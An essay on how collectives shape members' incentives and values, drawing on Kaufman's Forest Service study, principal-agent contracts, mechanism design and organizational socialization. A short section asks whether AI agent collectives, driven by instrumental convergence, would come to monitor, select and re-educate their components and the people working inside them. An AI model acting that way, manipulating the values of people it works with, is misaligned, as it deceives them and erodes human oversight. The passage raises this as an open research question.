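# How collectives shape their members' incentives and values, and whether AI collectives would do the same

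## Why a collective needs to shape its members

A collective is a set of agents, human or artificial, whose combined actions are meant to serve a common goal. Firms, armies, churches and government agencies are examples. Their members arrive with aims of their own, so part of the work of running any large collective is getting them to act for the common goal. Managers do this by paying members, checking on them, turning some applicants away and teaching newcomers what to care about.

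The US Forest Service of the 1950s used nearly all of these methods on its rangers, whom its leaders could rarely watch. The Service runs the national forests, and each ranger, near the bottom of its hierarchy, was in charge of one district. Rangers fought fires, managed commercial use of the land, provided for visitors and protected the forest, mostly far from any superior. In *The Forest Ranger*, Herbert Kaufman (1960) asked why an agency so dispersed had not fragmented. He did an ethnographic study of five rangers in different parts of the country, according to *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book.

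Rangers could easily have departed from the Service's policy. Messages between Washington and the districts could go astray, small work crews developed their own norms, and rangers had personal preferences about how to run a forest. Kaufman also worried about "capture", meaning that a ranger who lived among the loggers, ranchers and miners whose use of the forest he regulated might come to care more about their needs than about the policy.

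### How the Service kept its rangers in line

The Service's leaders first reduced what rangers had to decide. Higher offices issued authorizations, directions and prohibitions, planned budgets and workloads, and settled disputes, so many decisions had already been made by the time a question reached the ranger. Kaufman called these "preformed decisions". O'Leary (2009) recounts in *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves* that as the threat of deviation grew, the leaders added more central controls and narrowed field officers' discretion.

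Such rules do little unless somebody notices when a ranger breaks them. Rangers therefore filed reports and kept official diaries, and inspectors visited them. Members of the public could appeal against a ranger's decision, which gave his superiors another source of information about him. To hide something, a ranger had to keep his diary, his reports and the state of the ground consistent with one another. The Service could punish rangers who broke the rules, and it filled its higher posts from within, so a ranger's promotion depended on people who had seen his record.

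Kaufman devoted a chapter to how the Service shaped the rangers themselves. It screened applicants for people who would fit, trained them after entry, and led them to identify with it, so that they treated its success as their own. In Kaufman's words, the Service "manipulate[d] the intellects and wills" of its members. Frequent transfers also helped, because a ranger who expected to move had less reason to side with his neighbours. Kaufman called the outcome "voluntary conformity". The rangers he met mostly cared more about the organization than about getting their own way.

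### Principals, agents and what the principal cannot see

Economists would call the Service's leaders the principal, the party that delegates a task, and the ranger the agent, the party that carries it out. Delegation is hard when the agent knows things the principal does not.

Hidden action is conduct by the agent that the principal cannot observe and so cannot reward or punish directly. If headquarters wants to know how much timber stands on a slope, a ranger can walk the slope and count, or he can guess from the road, and the completed form may look the same either way. Hidden action gives rise to moral hazard, in which an agent takes too little care because somebody else bears part of the loss. Hidden information is knowledge that the agent has and the principal lacks. The ranger knows which pastures the cattle have worn out, and before he joined, he knew whether he cared about forests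 or just wanted a steady salary. When applicants hide their qualities before they are hired, the result can be adverse selection, in which the terms on offer attract the wrong applicants and the principal cannot tell them from the right ones.

A little notation helps to separate the remedies. Say that a member chooses the action *a* with the highest total

*v*(*a*) + *r*(*a*),

where *v*(*a*) is what the action is worth to the member in itself, counting the effort it takes and anything the member cares about in its results, and *r*(*a*) is whatever the collective attaches to it, such as pay, a better posting or a reprimand. Incentive shaping changes *r* and leaves *v* as it is: the member gains or loses something different by the action but wants the same things as before. Value shaping changes *v*, that is, what the member wants or believes to be right.

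Hidden action restricts *r*. The principal cannot attach a reward to the action itself, only to some trace of it that reaches headquarters. Let walking the slope cost the ranger 3 units of effort and guessing from the road cost him 1. If both produce the same form, both earn the same *r*, and no rise in pay for completed forms will get him up the hill. He walks only if an accurate count is worth more than 2 units to him for its own sake. The leaders can send an inspector, which creates a new trace and lets *r* differ between the two actions. They can also teach the ranger to care about accurate counts, or hire someone who already does. (Selection of that kind changes nobody's values. It changes who holds the job.)

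Most of the Service's methods fit one of these categories. Preformed decisions reduced the actions open to a ranger, diaries and inspections added traces, promotion and sanctions set *r*, and training worked on *v*. Transfers fit more than one, because a good posting was a reward, and moving a man every few years also kept him from forming local loyalties that would have changed what he wanted.

### How well it worked, and for how long

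Kaufman's study shows a cohesive agency that used many methods to become so. It does not show which of them worked, because it covers only five rangers in one agency during a good period, with no comparison to a similar agency that didn't use the training or the transfers.

Fleischman (2017), in *Questioning Kaufman*, compares the Forest Service that Kaufman described with the Forest Service of recent years and with the forest departments of India. The latter two have similar structures to the first but get poorer results. Fleischman attributes the difference to politics, particularly how far the public agrees on what the forests are for, how much corruption there is, and what the agency's outside supporters are trying to achieve. Kaufman had set such matters aside in 1960 as largely extraneous to his argument. In a one-page reply, *Let's Look Again*, Kaufman (2017) objected that the first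 part of his book deals with political pressures on the Service, and that he had meant only to describe how policy became action in the field. The reply describes his aims fairly but doesn't rebut Fleischman's cases. Those cases make it unlikely that a collective could produce members like the Service's rangers just by copying its methods, though internal methods may still matter, since Fleischman also finds that politics changed the structures themselves.

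The Service also came to rely less on these methods. Connie Bullis restudied it for her Purdue dissertation, *Communication as Unobtrusive Control* (1984), using interviews, observation of meetings and a questionnaire with two scales of identification. Foresters identified with the Service more than other staff did, and identification varied strongly with rank and length of service. Transfers, isolated offices, selection for similarity and indoctrination sessions had all become less common than in the older accounts. Staff identified less with the Service than before, and it used more obtrusive controls. This is what one would expect if organizations monitor members more when shared values weaken, but Bullis compared her measurements with earlier scholars' descriptions, which is weaker evidence than two surveys taken years apart.

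Kaufman warned in 1960 of "the hazards of managerial success", because an agency whose members agree so thoroughly may struggle to adapt when its surroundings change. The environmental, civil rights and women's movements later put the Service under this kind of strain, and in a 2006 afterword he judged that his concern had been justified.

Shaping a member's values can also lead him to resist orders that conflict with them. O'Leary describes Claude Ferguson, who joined the Service in 1940 as a fire lookout while still in high school. He worked in national forests in Missouri, Wisconsin, Illinois and Michigan before transferring to Indiana in 1966, a pattern of moves that fits Kaufman's model. In the early 1970s his successor as forest supervisor decided to open trails for off-road vehicles in the Hoosier National Forest, although written public comments ran 20 to 1 against. Ferguson thought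 the trails were illegal and dangerous. He pointed out that they broke the Service's own construction standards and damaged soil on land that the government had bought to protect streams.

A Service regulation required employees to stay out of public controversies. Ferguson nevertheless helped the Izaak Walton League, a conservation group, draft an administrative appeal, at first without revealing his role. He then wrote an affidavit for its lawsuit. The League sued on October 19, 1974, and five days later the court ordered a halt.

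O'Leary presents Ferguson as a departure from the norms Kaufman described, and he did depart from the norm of obedience. But he used the Service's own rules and stated purposes to fight his supervisor. A member who has adopted a collective's aims may hold its leaders to them, which a member working only for pay has less reason to do.

### Barnard's two methods

Kaufman named Chester Barnard among the writers who had made him curious about how organizations influence their lowest ranks. Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, and his book *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) drew an early distinction between shaping incentives and shaping values. An organization can get the effort it needs by offering people things they already want, which Barnard called the "method of incentives", or by changing what they want, which he called the "method of persuasion".

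Barnard doubted that any organization could last without using both objective incentives and "changing states of mind". In a passage reproduced on Quotewise, a quotation site, he wrote that most industrial organizations emphasize the former, while patriotic and religious ones rely mainly on the latter. He was generalizing from his experience as an executive, offered no measurements, and presented the claim as what seemed probable to him.

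Barnard thought persuasion was necessary because people respond to different inducements, their interests shift over time, and an organization can probably never offer all the inducements that would move everyone it needs. In the notation above, persuasion that raises *v* lowers the *r* that the collective has to provide. For example, a ranger who already cares enough about an accurate count needs no bonus for walking the slope. Barnard's idea of persuasion included coercion, which he thought suited only to exceptional situations, and rationalization, which means convincing people that they ought to take part or that it is in their interest to do so. It also included the "inculcation of motives", the deliberate instilling of new wants, which comes closest to value shaping as defined here.

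Barnard counted prestige and inducements that arise from relations between people as incentives, along with money. A medal is an incentive to a soldier who already wants honour, whereas teaching a recruit to want honour is persuasion. In practice, a medal ceremony may both reward the soldier and teach the recruit to want honour.

### When a collective has a goal of its own

So far the common goal has been whatever the leaders of the Forest Service wanted from the rangers. Some collectives have no leaders, or have leaders who disagree, and it is less clear what it means for such a collective to have a goal.

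The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit answer with an account of group agents in their book *Group Agency* (2011). A group agent is a collective organized so that we can ascribe settled beliefs and goals to the collective itself, along with the capacity to act on them even when circumstances change. A political party, a trade union or a state is usually a group agent, but a crowd leaving a stadium is not.

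A group's views must also be consistent if it is to act on them, and ordinary voting does not guarantee this. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit gives an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if either the first trial used inadmissible evidence or somebody forced the appellant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
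|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet a majority rejects each of the only two grounds for a retrial while a majority favours the retrial itself. If the court votes on the conclusion, it grants the retrial but has no reason for it that most of its members accept. If it votes on each ground and draws the conclusion from those votes, it refuses a retrial that two of the three judges think the law demands.

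Replacing majority rule with another rule does not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that, for questions connected in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, give all members equal weight, treat every proposition by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. A group that wants to stay consistent therefore has to relax one of the other requirements. Many committees that award prizes or decide promotions under fixed criteria face the same choice as the court. They can let votes on the grounds settle the conclusion, but the group may then reach a conclusion that most of its members disagree with. List and Pettit take this as evidence that a group's attitudes are not simply a tally of its members' attitudes.

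Critics object that this view assumes sincere voting. Suppose the court decides by voting on each ground, and Judge A cares mainly about getting the appellant a retrial. A can vote that there was a forced confession without believing it. The vote on that ground then becomes two to one in favour, and the court grants the retrial. The court appears to have reached by reasoning a result that A secured by voting insincerely.

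The objection weakens the claim that such groups reliably think for themselves, but it also shows why a group agent would need to shape its members. The court's procedure works only if the judges report what they believe, and others can't observe their beliefs. It also requires judges A and B to carry out a refusal that both think is wrong. The court could penalize judges it catches voting insincerely, appoint people known for their honesty, or train judges to respect the procedure even when they dislike the outcome. These are the same methods the Forest Service used, though the court has no headquarters to set its goal.

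### The question for AI collectives

An AI organization is a collective whose members are language-model agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. One agent may hand a subtask to another and see only the report that comes back, so hidden action can arise between agents as it did between Washington and a ranger's district. People may also work within the organization, supplying information or approving decisions.

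Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. The thesis has critics, but if it holds for collectives, having members who reliably work toward the collective's goal seems to be one of those intermediate goals.

Would an AI collective that pursues a goal come to reward, monitor, select and re-educate its components, as human collectives do with their members? Would it do the same to the people working inside it?

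## Changing what members gain: contracts and mechanism design

A principal who cannot see a member's effort can still pay for results that effort tends to improve. Headquarters might pay a ranger more when his timber estimate is close to the volume loggers later cut. This gives him a reason to walk the slope but also makes his income depend on luck, since a storm may bring down half the trees before the loggers arrive. Much of the economics of contracts is about how closely pay should follow results that reflect both effort and luck.

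### One member, one task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a model simple enough to solve by hand. With a single task, output is

*x* = *e* + *ε*,

where *e* is the member's effort and *ε* is noise with an average of zero and variance *σ*². The principal sees *x* but not *e*, and pays *s* + *b*·*x*, a salary plus a share *b* of output. Effort costs the member *c*·*e*²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the one before. From here on, *r* stands for the member's aversion to risk. Noise gives his pay a variance of *b*²*σ*², which he dislikes as much as a certain loss of *r*·*b*²*σ*²/2. The job is therefore worth

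*s* + *b*·*e* − *c*·*e*²/2 − *r*·*b*²*σ*²/2

to him. (The risk term is exact if the noise follows a normal distribution and the member's dislike of a given gamble does not vary with his wealth.)

The member picks the effort that makes this sum largest. One more unit of effort earns him *b* and costs him *c*·*e*, so he stops at *e* = *b*/*c*, whatever his salary.

The principal keeps *e* − *s* − *b*·*e* on average. Adding the two positions together gives the surplus, *e* − *c*·*e*²/2 − *r*·*b*²*σ*²/2. The salary cancels, because it only moves money from one party to the other. The principal therefore does best to choose the *b* that maximizes the surplus and then set *s* just high enough for the member to take the job. Putting *e* = *b*/*c* into the surplus gives

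*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *r*·*b*²*σ*²/2,

which is largest where 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *r*·*σ*²·*b* = 0, or

*b* = 1/(1 + *r*·*c*·*σ*²).

The best share is smaller when the member fears risk more, when results are noisier, or when his effort responds less to pay (a high *c*). With *c* = 1 and *r*·*σ*² = 1, the possible contracts compare as follows.

| Share *b* | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
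|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the principal could see effort, it would pay a fixed wage for *e* = 1 and the surplus would be 0.5, an outcome economists call the first best. When effort is hidden, the parties lose half of that surplus. A share of 1 would raise effort to the first-best level, but the member would then bear so much risk that the surplus would be zero.

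By the same arithmetic, if better inspection halves the variance, the best share rises to two thirds and the surplus to 0.33, so the inspection is worth paying for if it costs less than about 0.08 per member. According to Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), a further measurement can improve a contract if and only if it gives the principal new information about what the member did. For example, an insurer should make a householder pay part of the loss after a burglary, because a burglary is some evidence that a door was left unlocked. But if the size of the loss has nothing to do with the lock, the householder's payment should not grow with the loss. By the same reasoning, a ranger's pay might depend on how his neighbours did in the same weather, although members have less reason to help each other when a principal ranks them against one another.

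Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that when a member can adjust his effort continuously as results come in, the best contract is a straight line in the final total. They think the model suits piece rates and commissions over a month or a quarter better than it suits a career. The economist James Mirrlees had shown that, under the assumptions about noise above, a principal could come as close as it liked to the first best with a flat wage and a terrible penalty for extremely bad results. Holmström calls this example extremely unrealistic. It relies on a member who chooses his effort once and never looks at how things are going. A salesperson with a monthly target does look, and if she is far below it on the 28th, she may hold her remaining sales back for the next month. A constant commission gives her no reason to do this.

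### Free riding in teams

Often the principal can see only a group's combined output, the case studied in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1982). Suppose ten members, each with *c* = 1, equally split an output that is the sum of their efforts, with no noise. At effort *e*, producing one more unit costs a member *e* and brings him a tenth of a unit, so he stops at *e* = 0.1, while the efficient effort is 1. Each member ends up with 0.095, but would get 0.5 if everyone chose the efficient effort.

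Unequal shares do not solve the problem. Efficiency requires that each member receive the whole of any extra unit he produces, so a team of ten would have to hand out ten units for each extra one. *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes by Border, derives this result for sharing rules that change smoothly with output. Holmstrom's theorem also covers rules with sudden jumps.

Holmstrom's solution is a principal outside the team who runs a scheme whose payments need not add up to output. For example, the principal promises each of the ten members 1 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. A member who expects the others to work would save at most 0.5 by slacking but lose 1, so he works. A partnership could not keep to this scheme, because if the partners missed the target, they would want to share whatever they had produced. Holmstrom saw the ability to enforce such a scheme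 as an advantage of firms whose owners are partly separate from the workforce.

The scheme is fragile. If each member expects the others to slack, he slacks too. Slight noise in output means members can be punished for bad luck, and the outsider who keeps the forfeited output would gain by bribing one member to miss the target. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work when members dislike risk. He proposed a "massacre" contract that punishes all members but one, chosen at random, when output is low. The spared member receives what the others lose, so the payments balance, and risk-averse members work to avoid the chance of being punished.

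*Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal observes only joint output, and reports that data from the US Current Population Survey fit this. A large collective therefore has more reason to look for evidence of each member's work, or to motivate members with something other than a share of the proceeds.

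### When only some of the work can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom discussed a dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing. A small example shows that both can happen together.

A teacher puts effort *e*₁ into basic skills, which tests measure perfectly, and *e*₂ into curiosity, which nobody can measure. A unit of the first is worth 1 to the school and a unit of the second is worth 2. Her cost is

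(*e*₁² + *e*₂²)/2 + *e*₁*e*₂/2 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂).

The middle term makes each task harder the more time she spends on the other. The last term represents her enjoyment of teaching, which leads her to do some of both tasks without a bonus. On a fixed salary she puts 0.67 into each task, and her work is worth 0.67 + 2 × 0.67 = 2. If the school then pays her the full value of the test results, a bonus of 1 per unit, her effort on basic skills rises to 2 and her effort on curiosity falls to 0. Test results triple, but the work is still worth 2 and she is more tired. The surplus, counting her enjoyment of the work, falls from 2.67 to 2.

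In this example the best bonus is zero, even though the measurement is perfect. Under perfect measurement, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the bonus equal to the value of a unit of effort on the measured task, minus the value of the effort it displaces from the unmeasured task. Here a unit of effort is worth 1 on the measured task and 2 on the unmeasured task, and each unit spent on the first displaces half a unit from the second, so the bonus is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the two tasks had helped each other, the best bonus would have been larger.

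They also show that a fixed wage can be best even for a member who does not mind risk. Suppose a building contractor is content to work a certain number of hours. If he is paid nothing extra for either timeliness or care, he will divide those hours as the homeowner asks. If he is offered any bonus for finishing on time, he will spend them all on speed. When care is essential to the job, the homeowner does better to offer no bonus, which may be why home remodelling contracts so rarely include one.

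Members can also raise a measure by doing things of no value. Holmström's main case is Wells Fargo, an American bank that rewarded branch managers for selling existing customers more products and measured their performance daily. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost much more through damage to its reputation. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 public schools. These cases show that members will game a measure under pressure, but not how often, since Holmström chose them because they were scandals.

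Besides weakening the bonus, a principal can forbid competing activities, for instance by requiring an employee to work in the office and take no other job. The Forest Service's "preformed decisions" worked in a similar way. Holmström argues that much of what people dislike as bureaucracy substitutes for performance pay where performance is hard to measure. The principal can also divide the work, giving the measurable tasks to one member on strong incentives and the rest to another on a salary.

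Firms' arrangements broadly fit this account. In the US electronics industry, Anderson and Schmittlein found that companies used their own sales staff rather than independent agents where individual performance was hard to evaluate. The independent agents lived on commission and could sell other firms' goods, while the employees had fixed wages and could not. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a fast-food franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically has no explicit incentive pay. Firms chose these arrangements, so comparing them can't establish that measurement was the reason, but the differences would be hard to explain with a theory in which pay only motivates a single kind of effort.

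### Supervisors who side with the people they supervise

Inspection helps only if the inspector reports what he finds. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) adds a supervisor between the principal and the agent. In the paper's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer checks a sample and reports to the owner, who sees only that the parts have arrived.

If the engineer and the worker have no secret dealings, the owner can solve the problem cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed salary, so that the engineer gains nothing by lying, and tying the worker's pay to the engineer's report. If they can make secret deals and a bad report would cost the worker 10, the worker would pay up to 10 for a good one, and an engineer on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing. Cutting the engineer's pay for each reported fault only gives him more reason to hide faults. In this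 extreme case, Tirole finds that the owner can get no information at any price and would not hire the engineer. The owner does better if something else, such as customers' complaints, eventually reveals quality, because the engineer's pay can then depend on it.

People can repay a supervisor's leniency without handing over money. Workers can refrain from striking or complaining, and a defence contractor can later hire the official who oversaw it. Tirole draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly took their workers' side. Tirole describes much of his other evidence as casual observation.

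Such favours depend on trust, which takes time to build, so Tirole concludes that a collective may want to keep the relationship between supervisor and supervised short, although a long one would give the supervisor a better knowledge of the work. His examples of short relationships are consultants, outside auditors and the mobile corps of French civil servants. The Forest Service's transfers similarly limited how long rangers and their neighbours knew each other. A collective may also replace supervisors' discretion with impersonal rules, since a foreman who cannot excuse an absence cannot offer to do so in exchange for a favour. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to an agent who pays the supervisor in advance to stop looking, in which case there is no false report for anyone to discover.

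### Asking members what they know

Before he became an economist, Holmström worked as a planner for Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. He was assigned to collect data for a computer model that top management would use to decide where to invest. Staff at the factories wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. He came to distrust the data and recommended dropping the project.

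The factories had hidden information, and asking for it gave them a reason to distort it. Mechanism design means choosing rules under which members who follow their own interests produce the outcome the designer wants. A mechanism takes messages from the members, such as bids, votes or cost estimates, and turns them into a decision and a set of payments. It is incentive compatible if each member does best by reporting truthfully. (In the contracts above, the same term means that the member would choose the effort the principal asks for.) If members are free to leave, they must also prefer taking part to staying out.

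Suppose a collective needs one of three members to do a job. The job would cost them 3, 5 and 8, and each knows only his own cost. In a second-price procurement auction, the member who reports the lowest cost does the job and receives the second-lowest reported cost as payment. If all three report truthfully, the first member does the job, receives 5 and gains 2.

He can't gain more by misreporting his cost. Any report below 5 still wins him the job and pays him 5, because his payment depends on the others' reports. Any report above 5 loses him the job and the gain of 2. The member whose cost is 5 could win only by reporting less than 3, and he would then be paid 3 and lose 2. The member whose cost is 8 would lose 5 in the same way. Reporting the true cost is the best reply to whatever the others report, so nobody needs to guess their reports.

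The collective gets the cheapest member for the job but pays him 2 more than his cost. It could refuse to pay more than 4, which would save 1 here, but then no one would do the job whenever every member's cost was above 4. The auction is also open to collusion. If the two losers agree to report 20, the winner receives 20 and can share the extra money with them.

The revelation principle lets a designer consider only mechanisms that ask members directly for their private information and make telling the truth each member's best reply, provided the others are truthful. A mechanism of this kind can produce any outcome that members would reach by behaving strategically under another mechanism, even one with several rounds of bidding or haggling.

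The proof builds the second mechanism from the first. In an auction where the lowest bidder wins and is paid his own bid, there might be three members whose costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. If the others do the same, each member does best to bid his cost plus a third of the difference between that cost and 10, so a member with a cost of 3 bids 5.33. The designer can instead ask for costs and promise to calculate each member's bid this way. A member who misreports his cost only makes the designer enter a bid that he would not have chosen himself. The outcome is the same as before, and no member can do better than to report his true cost if the others report theirs. So if no truthful mechanism can achieve an outcome, no mechanism can. The proof assumes that the designer will use the reports as promised, which the Ahlstrom factories had reason to doubt.

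In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used this method to prove that some goals cannot all be met together. For example, one division of a firm may have a machine that another could use. Each knows only what the machine is worth to itself, and either might value it more. Extending the auction's payment rule would make honesty best for both. But if the machine is worth 4 to the seller and 7 to the buyer, the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 7, so someone else must supply the other 3. They proved that, when the two values are independent and their possible ranges overlap, no rule can ensure that the machine is sold whenever the buyer values it more, that both sides are willing to take part, and that no outside money is needed.

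The theorem still allows trade and most of the gains from it. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best rule that needs no subsidy completes the sale only when the buyer's value is higher by at least 0.25, and this achieves about 84% of the possible gains. A collective with a head office can also cover the deficit or order the divisions to take part. But ordering them to take part does not reveal what the machine is worth to each division, and a member who can resign can still refuse.

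### Preferences the designer takes as given

All these models assume that a member's values and his dislike of effort and risk stay fixed. This assumption can fail even when nobody tries to change his values, because pay sometimes weakens his own motivation, an effect known as crowding out.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note in passing that if the agent and the principal have the same objective, the first best can be reached without incentive pay. The linear contract can also describe cases between that one and ordinary self-interest. Suppose the member values each unit of output at *w* for its own sake, in addition to his pay, and dislikes risk only in his pay. With *c* = 1, he chooses effort *e* = *b* + *w*. If *r*·*σ*² = 1 as well, the surplus, excluding his satisfaction in the results, is largest at *b* = (1 − *w*)/2. Raising *w* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the best share from 0.5 to 0.25, and raises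 effort from 0.5 to 0.75 and the surplus from 0.25 to about 0.44. With *w* = 1, the member works at the first-best level on a fixed salary, and the surplus is 0.5.

A principal that could instil that much concern for less than 0.25 per member would gain by doing so, provided the job is as hard to measure as this one. Where inspection is cheap, the principal gains less and may as well inspect. The principal has more reason to instil concern in a large team, where each member's share of the proceeds is tiny, and in work like the teacher's, where a bonus does harm. An engineer who cares about faulty parts will also be harder to bribe.

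## Changing what members value: training, culture and identity

A collective that wants its members to care about its work usually starts shaping their values in their first few weeks. Socialization is the process by which newcomers take on a collective's norms, skills and aims. According to *Breaking Them In or Revealing Their Best?* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013), most research on socialization rests on two assumptions. The first is that newcomers are easy to influence because they are anxious, having given up familiar routines and wanting to fit in. The second is that structured training can produce much the same result from very different people.

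### Breaking newcomers in

*Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, working paper 1977, book chapter 1979) sorts the ways organizations handle newcomers into six choices.

| Choice | Example of the first | Example of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Recruits go through boot camp together | An apprentice learns alone from one craftsman |
| Formal or informal | A police academy keeps trainees apart from working officers | A clerk learns at her desk |
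| Sequential or random | A doctor passes through medical school, internship and residency in order | A future manager rotates through posts in no set order |
| Fixed or variable | Recruits know that training lasts ten weeks | Nobody tells a junior manager when promotion will come |
| Serial or disjunctive | A veteran trains the rookie who will do the same job | The first holder of a new post has nobody to copy |
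| Investiture or divestiture | A firm tells an experienced recruit to carry on as she is | A military academy removes the signs of recruits' former lives |

The last choice concerns values most directly. Divestiture strips away a newcomer's old identity, while investiture affirms it. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton open *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (2005) with an example of divestiture from the first day at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. New cadets undress to their underwear, have their hair cut off and put on uniforms. Each must then salute an older cadet and report to him in a set form of words, repeating it until he gets it exactly right. A company practises investiture when it hires an engineer for her reputation, gives her a laboratory and asks what else she needs, because it wants the values and habits she already has.

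West Point combines divestiture with several of the other choices. Cadets train as a group, away from home, on a fixed timetable, so for some weeks they can compare themselves only with each other and their instructors.

Later researchers mostly merged the six choices into a single scale. It runs from institutionalized socialization, a shared and structured programme such as boot camp or Disney's "Traditions 101" course, to individualized socialization, in which newcomers are left to manage on their own. Ashforth and Saks (1996), in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates who had gone through institutionalized programmes identified more with their employers, felt more committed and were less inclined to quit. They also changed less about how they did their jobs and rated their own performance lower than graduates with individualized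 training did. These findings rely on the graduates' own reports, and firms that run structured programmes may simply be better places to work.

The scale has another flaw, which Cable and colleagues trace to a 1986 questionnaire. Van Maanen and Schein thought a firm might invest in drawing out what a recruit brings, but the questionnaire treats individualized socialization as the absence of any programme. It also puts investiture, which affirms a recruit's existing identity, at the institutionalized end, reversing the original scheme. A high score therefore can't show that recruits identified with the firm because it stripped away their identities.

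### Identity as part of the payoff

Akerlof and Kranton treat what West Point does to its cadets as an investment. In their model a member thinks of himself as either an insider or an outsider, and each category comes with an ideal level of effort, *e*\*. His utility is

(value of pay) − *e* + *I* − *t*·|*e*\* − *e*|,

where *e* is his effort, *I* is what he gets from belonging to his category, and *t* is how much it hurts him to fall short of the ideal or to exceed it. An insider's ideal is high effort. An outsider's is low effort, and he feels foolish working hard for people he doesn't regard as his own.

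Suppose that working hard rather than slacking is as unpleasant to a member as losing 2 in pay, and raises the chance of a good result from 40% to 80%. The principal sees only the result. Without identity, a bonus *B* for a good result raises the member's expected pay from working hard by 0.4·*B*, so the bonus must be at least 5. An insider with *t* = 0.5 also loses 1 by slacking, so a bonus of 2.5 is enough. At *t* = 1 he needs no bonus. An outsider with *t* = 0.5 loses 1 by working hard, so he needs a bonus of 7.5. Bonuses make pay depend partly on luck, and members want compensation for that risk. The firm therefore saves money by turning outsiders into insiders whenever the training costs less than the pay it replaces.

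Akerlof and Kranton support the model mainly with ethnographies of workplaces and armies. These are good evidence that people talk and behave as if such ideals mattered to them, but they contain no estimate of *t*.

In the model, it is also up to the organization to define the ideal. A ranger who believes that a good ranger follows the manual will follow it even where it harms the forest, while one whose ideal is a healthy forest may end up helping to draft an appeal against his own Service, as Claude Ferguson did.

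### What acquired concern is worth

The linear contract can put a price on concern for results. Write *θ* for the value that a member puts on each unit of output apart from his pay (*w* above). For any *c*, he chooses *e* = (*b* + *θ*)/*c*. If the surplus leaves out his satisfaction, the same steps as before give a best share of

*b* = (1 − *θ*)/(1 + *r*·*c*·*σ*²).

In the earlier example, with *c* = 1 and *r*·*σ*² = 1, raising the member's concern from 0 to 0.5 increased the surplus from 0.25 to 0.4375, so the change in values is worth 0.1875 per member per period. Half of this gain comes from the extra effort and half from the smaller risk the member bears.

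The gain depends heavily on how noisy the results are. In the next table, *c* stays at 1 and *θ* rises from 0 to 0.5 under three levels of noise.

| *r*·*σ*² | Best share, *θ* = 0 | Best share, *θ* = 0.5 | Surplus, *θ* = 0 | Surplus, *θ* = 0.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

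In the noisiest case pay hardly works, and concern is worth ten times as much as in the least noisy one.

Each increase in concern adds less than the one before. Moving *θ* from 0 to 0.5 yields three quarters of the gain from moving it to 1. Above 1, the member works too hard. At *θ* = 1.5 the surplus is no higher than at 0.5, and the best share is negative, meaning a charge on output to discourage effort.

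The surplus so far leaves out the member's satisfaction. Counting it adds *θ*·*e* to the surplus, the terms in *θ* cancel when one solves for the best share, and that share returns to 1/(1 + *r*·*c*·*σ*²), here 0.5. Effort is 1, the surplus is 0.875, and the same change in values is worth 0.625. Economists usually count whatever people enjoy, but it is less obvious that they should when the collective produced the taste and the member might have refused it if asked beforehand.

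The collective's own gain depends on whether the member will accept lower pay in exchange for the satisfaction. If he gives up one unit of pay for each unit of satisfaction, and his alternative to the job is worth zero, the collective keeps the whole 0.875. After the training, his effort doubles from 0.5 to 1 and his average pay halves from 0.25 to 0.125. His fixed salary comes out at minus 0.375, meaning that he pays for his post, so few collectives could go this far. *The Economics of Higher Purpose* (Thakor and Quinn, 2013) derives a milder version, in which principals with a purpose beyond profit spend less on pay than principals who want only wealth. The agents in that model already value the purpose when they arrive, so the saving comes from matching people to jobs rather than from training them.

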